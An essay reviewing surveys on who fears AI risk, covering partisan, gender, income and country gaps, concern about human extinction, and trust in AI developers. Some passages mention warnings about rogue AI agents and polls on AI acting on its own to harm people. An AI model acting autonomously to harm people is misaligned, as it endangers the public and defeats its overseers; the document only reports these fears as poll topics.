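*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of 400 users of MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, who rated the risk of relying on AI from 0 to 100. Among people of the same age, gender, income and education, those who were one standard deviation more socially conservative rated driverless cars 0.22 standard deviations riskier on average, and medical diagnosis by AI 0.14 riskier. The difference for AI in general was 0.08, which was not statistically significant. These effects are small, and conservatism on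 its own accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings of driverless cars and almost none of the variation for AI in general.

The participants had first read that AI might put people out of work or even turn against them, so conservatives may have been reacting more strongly to that warning. A later experiment with 502 people left the warning out and randomly assigned half of them to rate AI that drives a car and half to rate AI that recommends music. Conservatives saw more risk in the car (0.27) but not in the music (0.04, not significant), where a mistake would only mean hearing a bad song. This suggests that they were concerned about the consequences of a mistake rather than about AI in general.

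The researchers proposed that conservatives are more sensitive to threats. That would explain the finding on driverless cars, but then conservatives should also fear nuclear waste and pollution more than liberals do, and the studies of older hazards found the reverse. A general sensitivity to threats therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The last two experiments tested whether arguments built on values conservatives tend to hold would increase their support for AI in health care. In one, 200 conservatives read either a case based on patriotism, tradition and reducing disease or one based on fairness and care. Their support was nearly identical (6.23 and 6.26). If conservatives distrusted AI because it seemed to belong to liberals, the patriotic version should have raised their support more. But a text of about 150 words may be too weak to change how someone sees a technology.

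### The party gap closes and reopens

National polls from the same period also showed that Republicans were more worried. The table shows what share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, told Pew they were more concerned than excited.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | mid-40s |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% |

Most of these figures come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate from Tech Brew (2025), which puts the gap that year at about 15 points. Republican concern rose until 2023 and then fell to slightly above its 2021 level, while Democratic concern rose throughout and rose much more overall.

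Polls from 2026 asked other questions, so they don't continue the series exactly, but in all of them Democrats were the more pessimistic party.

| 2026 polls | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Negative effect on society (Pew, February) | 43% | 37% |
| Negative effect on the United States (Annenberg, June–July) | 41% | 36% |
| Negative effect on jobs (Annenberg, June–July) | 66% | 50% |
| Negative effect on the environment (Annenberg, June–July) | 58% | 37% |
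| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June) | 71% | 66% |

Pew Research Center found that about equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were unsure, so leaving out unsure respondents barely changes the first row. The gap between the parties is modest on general questions and much larger on the environment, which they disagreed about long before AI. In both parties, 57% expected AI to help medical research, which neither party opposes.

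The gap between the parties over the pace of AI may have grown during the year. In late spring, YouGov (2026) found a gap of only 5 points. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, in which about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. By then some leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and President Trump was resisting one, so Republicans may have been following their president. However, different organisations ran the two polls and treated unsure respondents differently, which could account for part of the change.

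### Can identity protection explain a gap that reverses?

The parties changed places between 2023 and 2026, and a fixed trait can't explain that change on its own. Neither a conservative fear of new things nor a conservative trust in industry can account for both the 2023 and the 2026 results.

In Kahan's theory, people respond to what a danger means for their group. That meaning can change, so the theory can explain a shift in partisan views of AI risk. In 2021, many conservatives saw the large technology companies as political opponents, and a warning about AI was also a warning about those companies. By 2026, a Republican administration was promoting AI, and the same warning had become a reason to regulate business and an argument against the president. That would have given conservatives a motive to dismiss the warning and liberals a motive to believe it.

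This explanation is easy to construct after the fact. If Republicans had become more worried instead, someone could have used the same theory to explain that, by citing the threat that AI poses to traditional jobs and family life. The change would be evidence for identity protection only if somebody had predicted it from the theory in advance.

A simpler possible explanation is that people copy the opinions of politicians they like, without feeling that their own standing is at stake. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI seems to have depended on which party held the presidency. Gottfried and colleagues report that between 2024, under a Democratic president, and 2026, under a Republican one, the share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Democrats also came to trust AI companies less than Republicans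 do.

People may also have changed parties without changing their opinions of AI. If young men who like technology became Republicans while people worried about AI left the party, each party's average would shift. Pew's yearly averages can't distinguish this from a real change of opinion.

Following the same people for several years could show whether copying politicians or protecting identity better explains the party gap. In the Annenberg polls, 1,241 people answered a question about AI's effect on the country twice, about four months apart, and their two answers correlated at 0.64. Many people therefore gave a somewhat different answer the second time, which suggests that events or politicians could still change opinions about AI. If people are copying politicians, their opinions should change after speeches, and the changes should be largest among those who pay attention to politics.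 If they are protecting their identity, the changes should be largest among those whose own status depends on AI's success or failure.

### Values and attitudes to AI

Party is only a rough stand-in for the values in Kahan's theory. O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, measured two of those values, individualism and egalitarianism, directly. In April and May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just finished an AI course in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. They also measured general dislike of risk and scepticism about technology, then asked respondents whether AI would benefit them and society, whether they supported its use, and whether somebody should manage or regulate it.

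The full statistical model accounted for 27% of the variation in how much people expected to benefit personally from AI, but only 13% when the researchers removed the direct effects of the four values.

Individualists expected more personal benefit from AI and supported it more, as they do with many technologies. Egalitarians did too, although they are usually the most worried about industrial hazards. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may see automated decisions as a check on unfair human hierarchies. More surprisingly, people who disliked risk more also supported AI more.

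The controls may partly explain these two results. The scale for scepticism about technology included statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", which come close to measuring perceived risk. Controlling for this scepticism means comparing egalitarians with other people who are equally afraid of technology. If egalitarian or cautious people were more afraid of technology to begin with, the control would remove that difference and make their values seem more favourable to AI than they are.

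The survey isn't a direct test of Kahan's theory because it measured expected benefit and support, not perceived risk. The researchers also analysed individualism and egalitarianism separately, whereas Kahan's predictions concern people who are both hierarchical and individualist, especially white men.

Results for particular uses of AI are closer to what the theory would predict. Conservatives were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of predictive policing and autonomous weapons, which strengthen institutions conservatives tend to favour. Whether conservatives appeared to support AI in a 2021 survey might therefore have depended on which uses it asked about.

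The students supported the use of AI more than the public did, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale. They were also more egalitarian and less individualistic. Expertise alone can't explain their greater support, since 81% of them were men and only 12% worked directly in AI.

### Rich countries and poorer countries

Income seems to relate to views of AI differently between countries than within the United States. Economics Observatory analysed polling that the research company Ipsos conducted for Stanford University's *AI Index* in 2025. In every country with a GDP per head below $36,000 after adjusting for local prices (roughly the level of Malaysia or Chile), people expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. People in richer countries were more pessimistic.

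Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*, a 25-country survey also from 2025, shows a less consistent pattern. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil. Brazil is much poorer than the other four, while South Korea, which is rich, had the lowest level of concern at 16%. The survey also can't show how concerned people are in the poorest countries, because Pew sorted the countries into only high-income and middle-income groups.

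The two surveys' results can both be true, because someone may expect AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks and still feel more concerned than excited about it.

Ipsos polls people online, which probably makes poorer countries look more optimistic about AI than they are. Where many people lack good internet access, those who answer online surveys are likely to be better educated and more urban than the rest of the country. In about half of Pew's countries, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI, so a poll that reaches too few of them will understate concern. This bias should be smaller in rich countries, where nearly everyone is online, so it would exaggerate the difference between rich and poor countries.

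Pew Research Center also found that people in richer countries had heard more about AI. People may grow warier as they learn what it can do, or newspapers in rich countries may print more alarming stories. It's also possible that people in fast-growing economies associate new technology with rising wages, while Italians and Greeks, after years of slow growth, associate it with losing what they have. None of these polls can show which explanation is right.

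### Why country averages can't test the pattern

The Ipsos results are national averages, so they don't show who within each country is worried about AI. They therefore can't establish that wealth makes people more worried, or that the older pattern has reversed. In this invented example, each country has equal numbers of richer and poorer people.

| Share worried about AI | Poorer people | Richer people | Whole country |
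|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Poor country | 40% | 20% | 30% |

In both countries, richer people are 20 points less worried than poorer people, but the rich country is 20 points more worried overall than the poor one. Someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that richer people worry more.

Something like this seems to happen in reality. The United States is one of the most worried countries in Pew's survey, but upper-income Americans are less pessimistic about AI than other Americans. Readers could make the same mistake with age and AI use, because the age group that uses chatbots most is the most pessimistic, yet heavy users are more optimistic than non-users.

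Social advantage is also relative. An engineer in Nairobi may earn less than a cashier in Chicago but have far more status and security than most Kenyans. If the power explanation is about people's position in their own society, comparing Kenya with the United States doesn't test it. The explanation could instead be about global power, but then Americans, whose companies build many of the leading AI systems, should feel unusually safe, and they don't.

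Age gaps in concern about AI vary widely between countries. Pew Research Center found that in Greece, 59% of older adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of younger ones. The American age gap on that question was small in 2025, so a finding about young Americans may not apply to young people elsewhere. Older people in many countries were less likely to answer, so the gaps among people with an opinion may be wider.

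Researchers know much less about most of the world. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. They found that 28% concerned the United States and about 10% concerned Germany, the next most studied country. They concluded that the effects of traits such as age, gender and education "are not uniform" and depend on the social setting and the kind of AI.

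Cross-national surveys could help show whether the gender gap is smaller in countries where women and men are more equal, a question the Swedish studies left open. Pew Research Center (2025) found that women were more worried about AI than men in some, but not all, of the 25 countries it surveyed. In the United Kingdom, which is fairly equal by international standards, 47% of women and 32% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. This 15-point gap is some evidence against the idea that equality eliminates the difference, but it comes from only one country.

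## Does the pattern hold for the risk of human extinction, and among those who warn of it?

Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, though far fewer think extinction is likely. In 2023, conservatives worried about extinction slightly more than liberals did, but they now worry less, as the older research would lead us to expect. People who often use AI, or say they know a lot about it, have tended to worry about extinction more than others. It's less clear whether women fear extinction more than men do.

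### How many people fear extinction?

A national Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026 found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat), while 25% had little or no concern. The poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which may have raised the level of concern.

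Quinnipiac's interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers. An earlier poll, from May, reached 1,316 adults and had a margin of error of 3.4 points (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In a sample of that size, the margin would be about 5 points for men or women alone, 7 points for the gap between them, and 10 points for Black adults. A poll of this size could easily miss a gender gap as large as the 7-point one in Pew's survey.

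"Concerned" is as ambiguous as a high risk rating. The think tank Rethink Priorities pointed out in 2023 that people who choose it might also be saying how anxious they feel. Polls get a much lower figure when they ask how likely extinction is. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*. YouGov asked in March about technology in general.

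| 2026 polls | Share who agree |
|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University, September) | 73% |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov, March) | 41% |
| Think AI is likely to cause human extinction (Jain, May–June) | 27% |
| Name AI as one of their top two political issues (Jain, May–June) | 6% |

Among people with an opinion, Quinnipiac's figure is still much higher than YouGov's (74% versus 48%). The wording probably explains some of the difference, because AI could threaten human survival without ending it. The warnings about rogue agents may explain some of the rest.

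Jain's title is a little unfair to voters, who can care about extinction and still put the cost of living and health care first. But his figures do show how little the fear of extinction affects political priorities. If 27% of voters think extinction is likely and 25% think so without ranking AI as a top issue, only about 2% both think extinction is likely and rank AI as a top issue. Most of the 6% who rank AI highly must therefore have other reasons.

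Quinnipiac also asked people which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Because respondents had to choose between the two, the share of Americans who fear autonomous AI may be higher than 33%. In another September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

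Most people want AI companies to be more careful, whichever danger they have in mind. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation.

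### Do women fear extinction more than men?

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults on Prolific and adjusted the results to match the population (Elsey and Moss, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, 2023). In the survey, 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. Men were about 1.5 times as likely as women to oppose a pause. Women were more likely to expect AI to do more harm than good and to want a federal agency to regulate it.

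But people can want a pause because they worry about jobs or fake videos. When the survey asked about extinction, 9% of respondents thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause it within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The group difference Elsey and Moss point out is that older people were less likely to think there was any chance of extinction. Women were more sceptical than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, so fear of a superhuman machine probably doesn't explain their greater support for a pause.

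In another question, respondents chose which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Republicans chose AI slightly more often than Democrats did (6% versus 3%), and men's answers differed from women's in a similar way. Because respondents could pick only one threat, these differences don't necessarily mean that Republicans or men see more risk of extinction from AI. Republicans were much less likely to choose climate change, so they had to choose something else more often, even if they considered AI no more dangerous than Democrats did.

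Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* describes a more recent survey of 403 Americans, which the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants separately rated 16 concerns about AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at everything and might harm humanity, ranked 13th. Its average rating was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), and most of the concerns below the top three had similar ratings.

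Women were slightly more concerned than men on average across the 16 items. They were more worried about autonomous weapons and inequality, with a correlation of 0.17 for each. Only spirituality had a large enough correlation with concern about superintelligence to be reported (0.20).

Men and women may differ in how much they worry about superintelligence, even though the study reported no gender gap. It reported only correlations above 0.15, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. The gender gap in negative expectations of AI in Pew's survey is about 0.2 standard deviations, and a gap of that size for superintelligence could have gone unreported.

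Fear of superintelligence also overlaps with other fears about AI. Travis M.'s *Study Report*, the technical account of the same survey, found that all 16 concerns were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. One underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. People who worry about job losses therefore tend to worry about superintelligence too, perhaps because a general feeling about AI influences every answer.

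Neither social class nor household income predicted overall concern, which doesn't fit the idea that advantaged people feel safer. But all the traits together explained only 8% of the variation, and race wasn't among them. In a YouGov poll from spring 2023, Black respondents seemed somewhat more concerned than white respondents about AI ending humanity. In 2026, Pew found no sign that Black adults were more pessimistic about AI's general effect on society. Both results could be true if Black Americans worry more about the worst outcomes but are less negative about everything else, or opinions may have changed in three years.

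### Liberals have become much more worried

Liberals and conservatives have quickly diverged in their concern about human extinction from AI. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The 17-point gap comes almost entirely from rising concern among liberals.

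If the gap arose because conservatives started dismissing the danger to defend business or the president, we might expect their concern to have fallen. It stayed about the same, although news about more capable AI might have raised concern in both groups while politics offset the rise among conservatives.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans consider the risks of AI very serious. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is much wider than the 6-point gap in Pew's February question about AI's effect on society. The wording may explain some of the difference, since a Republican who considers the risks "somewhat serious" wouldn't count in YouGov's figure but could still expect a negative effect.

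### Are people who know AI better less afraid of extinction?

Pew found that AI experts expected far more good from AI than the public did, and in the Annenberg poll heavy users were less pessimistic than people who hadn't used AI recently. For extinction, most of the evidence suggests the opposite, that people more familiar with AI are more worried.

In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally worried about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so frequent users weren't just more anxious about everything. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 YouGov survey of 1,110 adults in which 36% worried about extinction, rising to 49% among those who said they knew a great deal about AI.

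Age could explain part of this, because young people use AI more and, in Rethink Priorities' survey, were more likely to think extinction possible. People who never use AI may also have been more likely to say they weren't sure. Some of those who said they knew a lot about AI may have got most of their knowledge from alarming videos about superintelligence.

Travis M. found no relationship between how much people said they knew and their average concern across the 16 items. Those items range from scams to job losses, and only 10 of the 403 participants called themselves experts, so the result is weak evidence about experts' fear of extinction.

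Working in technology doesn't seem to make people feel safer either. In YouGov's March survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, about the same as the 41% of all adults. Fewer people in the tech group were unsure, and among those with an opinion, the figures were 46% for that group and 48% for all adults. The category is broad, though, and might include a former salesperson at a phone company, who would have no more control over AI than anyone else.

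### Why are so many of the people who warn of catastrophe white men?

Many of the best-known people who warn that AI could kill everyone are highly educated white men in technology. But the power explanation suggests that this group should be unusually calm about AI, because its members have status and money, and some of them decide how AI companies build their systems.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, mostly men and nearly all white. The article also says that few women work in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from causing serious harm, especially in technical roles. These are a journalist's observations, not a count, and the protesters may also differ from AI safety researchers.

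Even if the description is accurate, it doesn't refute the white male effect, which is a difference between averages. About 80 million white men live in the United States. If 10,000 of them had devoted their careers to preventing an AI catastrophe, they would be one in 8,000, too few to noticeably affect a national poll. The 1994 study also found many worried white men.

If most of the people who warn of human extinction are men, that doesn't show that the pattern has reversed either. Most of them come from technical fields where men outnumber women, so we would expect most of them to be men even if women in those fields were more worried. Here is an invented example with 1,000 AI researchers.

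| Invented figures | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 750 | 250 |
| Share who expect a catastrophe | 20% | 30% |
| Number who expect a catastrophe | 150 | 75 |

Women researchers are one and a half times as likely as men to be worried, but two-thirds of the worried researchers are men because men outnumber women among researchers. Counting the people who sign letters or give interviews would therefore make men look more worried than women. Press coverage could make this impression more misleading if journalists mostly call people who are already famous.

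People who warn about AI are a selected group, like the 246 low-scoring white men in the 1994 study. They warn largely because they think the danger is high, so we can't use their fear to estimate how worried white men are in general.

Their existence does count against the simplest version of the knowledge explanation, in which people stop worrying once they understand a technology. It is also harder to reconcile with the power explanation, unless these men feel less in control of AI than outsiders assume. A researcher at a leading company may be well paid and still think competition will force the company to take risks that nobody inside it wants.

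Identity protection could lead people either to dismiss the risk of extinction or to believe in it. A man who has spent ten years warning about superintelligence would lose standing if the danger turned out to be imaginary, so he has a motive to believe in it. This is speculation, and having a motive doesn't make either view wrong.

### Do these messengers put other people off?

Some people who work on AI risk think the field needs more varied spokespeople. People may judge a danger partly by whether others like them are worried about it. If women and non-white people hear about extinction almost entirely from white men with technical backgrounds, they may see it as a niche interest of those men rather than a threat to themselves.

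John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer that the movement needs "an army of surrogates who are regular people". Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, objected that a field without brown people in it wouldn't find solutions that benefit him. His objection is about whose interests the field serves, so it could be right even if audiences don't care who is speaking.

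The commentator Anton Leicht doubts that a popular movement would help. He thinks that the field's credibility as a source of expertise is one of its main strengths, and that a movement built around data centres and child safety might drop the issue of extinction altogether. If he is right, an expert who seems remote from ordinary life could still be persuasive.

In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, women were more supportive of a pause than men. This finding is the usual reply to the worry that white male messengers put women off. It is a fair reply to the claim that women have rejected the whole cause, but it doesn't show that the messengers have no effect, because women might have been even more supportive if they had heard the warning from other women. Support for a pause is also a poor measure of whether people believe the warning about extinction.

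People's stated reasons for disagreeing don't support the worry much either. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities polled Americans on a Center for AI Safety statement signed by many prominent researchers and executives. The statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 59% agreed with it while 26% disagreed. In a follow-up survey with new respondents, 36% of those who disagreed said other problems were more important, 23% didn't believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it wasn't a threat yet. Dislike of the people giving the warning wasn't a recurring theme. But people don't always know why they believe something, and few would admit that they had ignored a warning because of who gave it.

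Transformer also cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which extinction ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. If white male messengers mainly put off people unlike themselves, we would expect extinction to rank higher among men than among women. But extinction could rank last in both groups and still worry one of them much more.

The change among liberals suggests that messengers might matter after all. In February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the best-known politicians on the American left, met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most prominent people warning about extinction. If liberals took the danger more seriously because politicians they liked were talking about it, that would be a messenger effect based on politics rather than race or gender. They may equally have been reacting to a Republican government that promotes AI, or to the technology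 itself.

An experiment could settle much of this fairly cheaply. Researchers would show everyone the same warning, randomly vary the race and gender of the person giving it, and ask how likely extinction is. If the worry about messengers is justified, women should find the warning more convincing from a woman, and the change of speaker should matter less to men. The speaker's job would have to stay the same, because if the white man were an engineer and the Black woman a nurse, researchers couldn't tell whether listeners had responded to the speaker's identity or expertise.

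## Who trusts AI developers and believes their safety claims?

Most Americans have little or no trust in the companies that develop AI, but the groups that see the most risk in AI don't always trust developers least. Women expect much more harm from AI than men do, yet men are almost as critical as women of how open businesses are about AI. Graduates expect less harm than non-graduates but are more critical of businesses. The questions about trust and openness were about companies in general, so the answers are weak evidence of whether people believe a particular safety claim.

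### How much do Americans trust AI companies?

Quinnipiac University found in September 2026 that 24% of Americans had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 3% who had a lot. Another 29% had little trust, and 45% had none.

People had slightly more confidence in companies than in company leaders. In Pew's February survey, Gottfried and colleagues asked how much confidence people had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. A third had at least some confidence, but only 8% had more than "some", and 59% had little or none.

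Twenty-one percent had no confidence at all, less than half the share who later had no trust at all in the leaders. People may find famous executives easier to dislike than companies. The warnings about rogue AI agents may also have hardened opinions before the September poll.

Distrust of AI executives extends to tech leaders generally. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33% of Americans told Pew in November that they had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about. Some respondents were presumably thinking of social media, so part of the distrust of AI companies may come from older complaints about the tech industry.

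Since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The trust figures come from Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly | 21% | 31% | 27% |
| Think AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |

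Trust rose when fewer people expected harm and fell when more people did, so the two seem to be related. But by 2026 the share of people who expected harm was almost back to its 2023 level, while trust was still 6 points higher. The trust question also covers every business that uses AI, so a bank with a chatbot counts as much as a company that builds the models.

People can trust AI companies and still want outside checks on them. In September, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Since 24% trusted the companies' leaders, at least 10% of Americans must have both trusted them and supported the standards.

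Some people want more AI regulation even though they don't expect AI to have a mainly negative effect. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer poll, 63% of heavy AI users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 29% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, so at least a third of heavy users were in this group.

### Gaps in trust and gaps in perceived risk

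In a March 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University asked the same 1,397 adults about perceived AI risk and distrust, so the results can be used to check whether the two are one attitude. If they are, a group that scores high on one should score about as high on the other.

The poll asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answer depends on expected benefits as well as perceived risk. The closest question to trust was whether businesses were doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, and 76% said they weren't. This is only a rough measure of trust, because someone could want more openness from a company they basically trust.

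The table leaves out people with no opinion. Most people in every group criticised businesses, which limited how large the percentage-point gaps on that question could be. The table therefore also shows each gap in standard deviations, assuming that opinions follow a bell curve. A minus sign means the second group was more critical.

| Groups compared | Expect more harm than good | Gap (standard deviations) | Say businesses aren't transparent enough | Gap (standard deviations) |
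|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 70% / 54% | 0.4 | 88% / 84% | 0.1 |
| Income under $50,000 / over $200,000 | 70% / 44% | 0.7 | 85% / 80% | 0.2 |
| No degree / degree | 65% / 56% | 0.2 | 84% / 90% | −0.3 |
| Baby boomers / Generation Z | 64% / 60% | 0.1 | 88% / 82% | 0.3 |
| Democrats / Republicans | 65% / 57% | 0.2 | 90% / 81% | 0.4 |

Women were 16 percentage points more likely than men to expect more harm than good from AI, but only 3 points more likely to say that businesses weren't transparent enough. The margin of error on the 3-point gap is about 5 points, so there may be no gender gap in trust, or one of up to 8 points.

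This counts against the idea that differences in trust explain the gender gap in attitudes to AI. If women saw more risk because they were less willing to believe companies' reassurances, they should also have been clearly more critical of those companies. The Shorenstein Center found that women trust AI itself less than men do, but that isn't the same as distrusting its developers.

Education shows the clearest contrast. Graduates were 9 points less likely than other people to expect more harm than good from AI, but 6 points more likely to criticise businesses. Politics explains little of the 6-point gap. Even if graduates were 20 points more Democratic than everyone else, the 10-point party gap would account for only about 2 of those points. Graduates may have a better idea of what a company could disclose. In the 1994 study, by contrast, the white men with very low risk scores were better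 educated and more trusting than other people.

Rich people's answers suggest that they trust AI more than the people who develop it. Among those with household incomes over $200,000, 32% trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time, compared with 18% of those earning under $50,000. Yet 48% of the richer group said the people and organisations leading AI development didn't represent their interests, about the same as the 45% in the poorer group. These figures are rough because the sample probably included only 100 to 200 people with incomes over $200,000.

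### Trust in companies has become partisan

Democrats and Republicans differed more in trust than in expected harm, and the same was true in Pew's larger survey. Gottfried and colleagues report that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, a 12-point gap. The parties differed by 6 points in the share who expected AI to harm society.

Two years earlier, the parties hardly differed in their trust in AI companies. The national figure was 59% in both years, so Democrats' distrust must have risen by about 6 points while Republicans' fell by about the same amount.

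The new gap, like the gap in expected harm, may be related to the Republican administration's support for the industry. If so, Democrats' distrust of AI companies in 2026 is partly distrust of the president and may fade under the next one.

Republicans and Democrats both had even less confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI than in the companies. The second American survey of older hazards found that white men trusted technology managers more than other people did but trusted the government less. On AI, by contrast, Republicans had more confidence than Democrats in both the companies and the government. Pew's party figures combine men and women of all races, however, so white men may answer differently.

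### Why young people trust businesses less

Bentley University reports that 79% of Americans under 30 don't trust businesses to use AI responsibly, the highest share of any age group, compared with about 73% of all adults. If under-30s make up a fifth of adults, they were 7 or 8 points more distrustful than everyone older. Gallup reports that 47% of under-30s in the same survey said AI did more harm than good, which works out to a similar gap of about 10 points.

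But in the March poll, baby boomers were more critical of businesses' transparency than Generation Z was. One explanation is that the two polls covered different failings. Marco Marabelli, a professor of computer information systems at Bentley, thinks young people fear that companies will replace them with AI and care more about the energy and water AI uses. Neither concern is about dishonesty, so many young people would still call a company irresponsible if it openly announced that it would never hire another junior employee.

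### No figures by race

The polls don't show whether the white male effect extends to trust in AI companies. Pew broke down the answers to its question about companies only by party, and the March poll's tables have no breakdown by race. Black Americans' relatively high trust in AI systems doesn't settle the question, because the same people may distrust the companies. In the small survey of Black women that Brookings published, much of the distrust was of the institutions using AI.

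White men might still trust AI companies more than everyone else does. This could be true despite a small overall gender gap if non-white women trusted companies more than non-white men did, or if the pattern were weak enough to fall within the margin of error. Finding out would require separate averages for white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women, which are also missing for perceived risk.

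### Whose interests does AI serve?

People may distrust developers because they think AI is being built for someone else. Pew Research Center's *Views of men, White adults are seen as relatively well-represented*, a chapter of its 2025 report on experts and the public, found that respondents thought AI design took the views of men and white adults into account more than those of other groups. In the Shorenstein Center's survey, both men and women said that AI development and AI-generated content represented men's needs better.

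News coverage may strengthen that impression. The Shorenstein Center analysed more than 78,000 American news articles about AI and found that headlines named men 14.6 times as often as women. A few famous chief executives could account for much of this gap, but articles also cited men as experts 4.3 times as often as women. Few respondents said they often saw women presented as experts in AI news.

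A man can think that AI suits men better without feeling that it serves him. A male warehouse worker, for example, may see that men run the AI companies and still think he has nothing in common with them. In its March poll, Quinnipiac University asked about this more personal kind of representation.

| Are the people and organisations leading AI development representing your interests? | Yes | No | Don't know enough to say | No, among people with an opinion |
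|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6% | 49% | 43% | 89% |
| Women | 4% | 45% | 49% | 92% |
| Republicans | 5% | 35% | 56% | 88% |
| Democrats | 4% | 54% | 42% | 93% |
| Say they know a great deal about AI | 9% | 64% | 27% | 88% |
| Say they know hardly anything | 1% | 29% | 69% | 97% |

Men were slightly more likely than women to answer no, but only because more of them had an opinion. Excluding people who said they didn't know enough shrinks the party gap from 19 points to about 6.

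People who said they knew a great deal about AI were more than twice as likely as people who knew hardly anything to say that AI's leaders didn't represent them. This doesn't show that learning about AI turns people against its leaders, because most people who knew hardly anything declined to judge, and almost all of those who did judge also said no. Even among people who felt well informed, only 9% thought AI's leaders represented them.

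### Does feeling unrepresented go with distrust?

In the same poll, for all five pairs of groups compared earlier, the group that felt less represented (among people with an opinion) was also more critical of businesses' transparency. Graduates fit this pattern even though they expected less harm than other people. On this rough check, feeling unrepresented matches distrust better than it matches expected harm.

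This is only modest evidence. Most of the differences in representation are 3 to 6 points, small enough to arise by chance, and the groups overlap, so the five matches aren't independent tests. Group averages also can't show whether the *same* people feel unrepresented and distrust companies. Researchers would need to compare individuals' answers to the two questions, ideally within each party, because Democrats are more likely to answer both negatively.

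Even if the link holds, distrust might come first. Someone who already dislikes AI companies will hardly say that they represent their interests.

Representation in AI design poorly explains racial differences in expected harm from AI. Respondents told Pew that AI design takes white adults' views into account relatively well, yet white adults are the racial group most likely to expect AI to harm society. Most white adults may feel no more similar to AI designers than to anyone else.

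### From general trust to a particular claim

These polls asked about trust in companies, businesses and leaders as a whole, not about specific safety claims, such as that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon or that a developer's agents stay within the limits it sets. Belief in such claims therefore has to be inferred from general trust.

That inference is weak because people can distrust a company for reasons unrelated to safety, such as layoffs, electricity bills or its close ties to a president. Asking about trust directly has the same problem. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) asked people in November 2026 to rate the leaders "in general", so a respondent who thought an executive was greedy but honest about test results couldn't say so.

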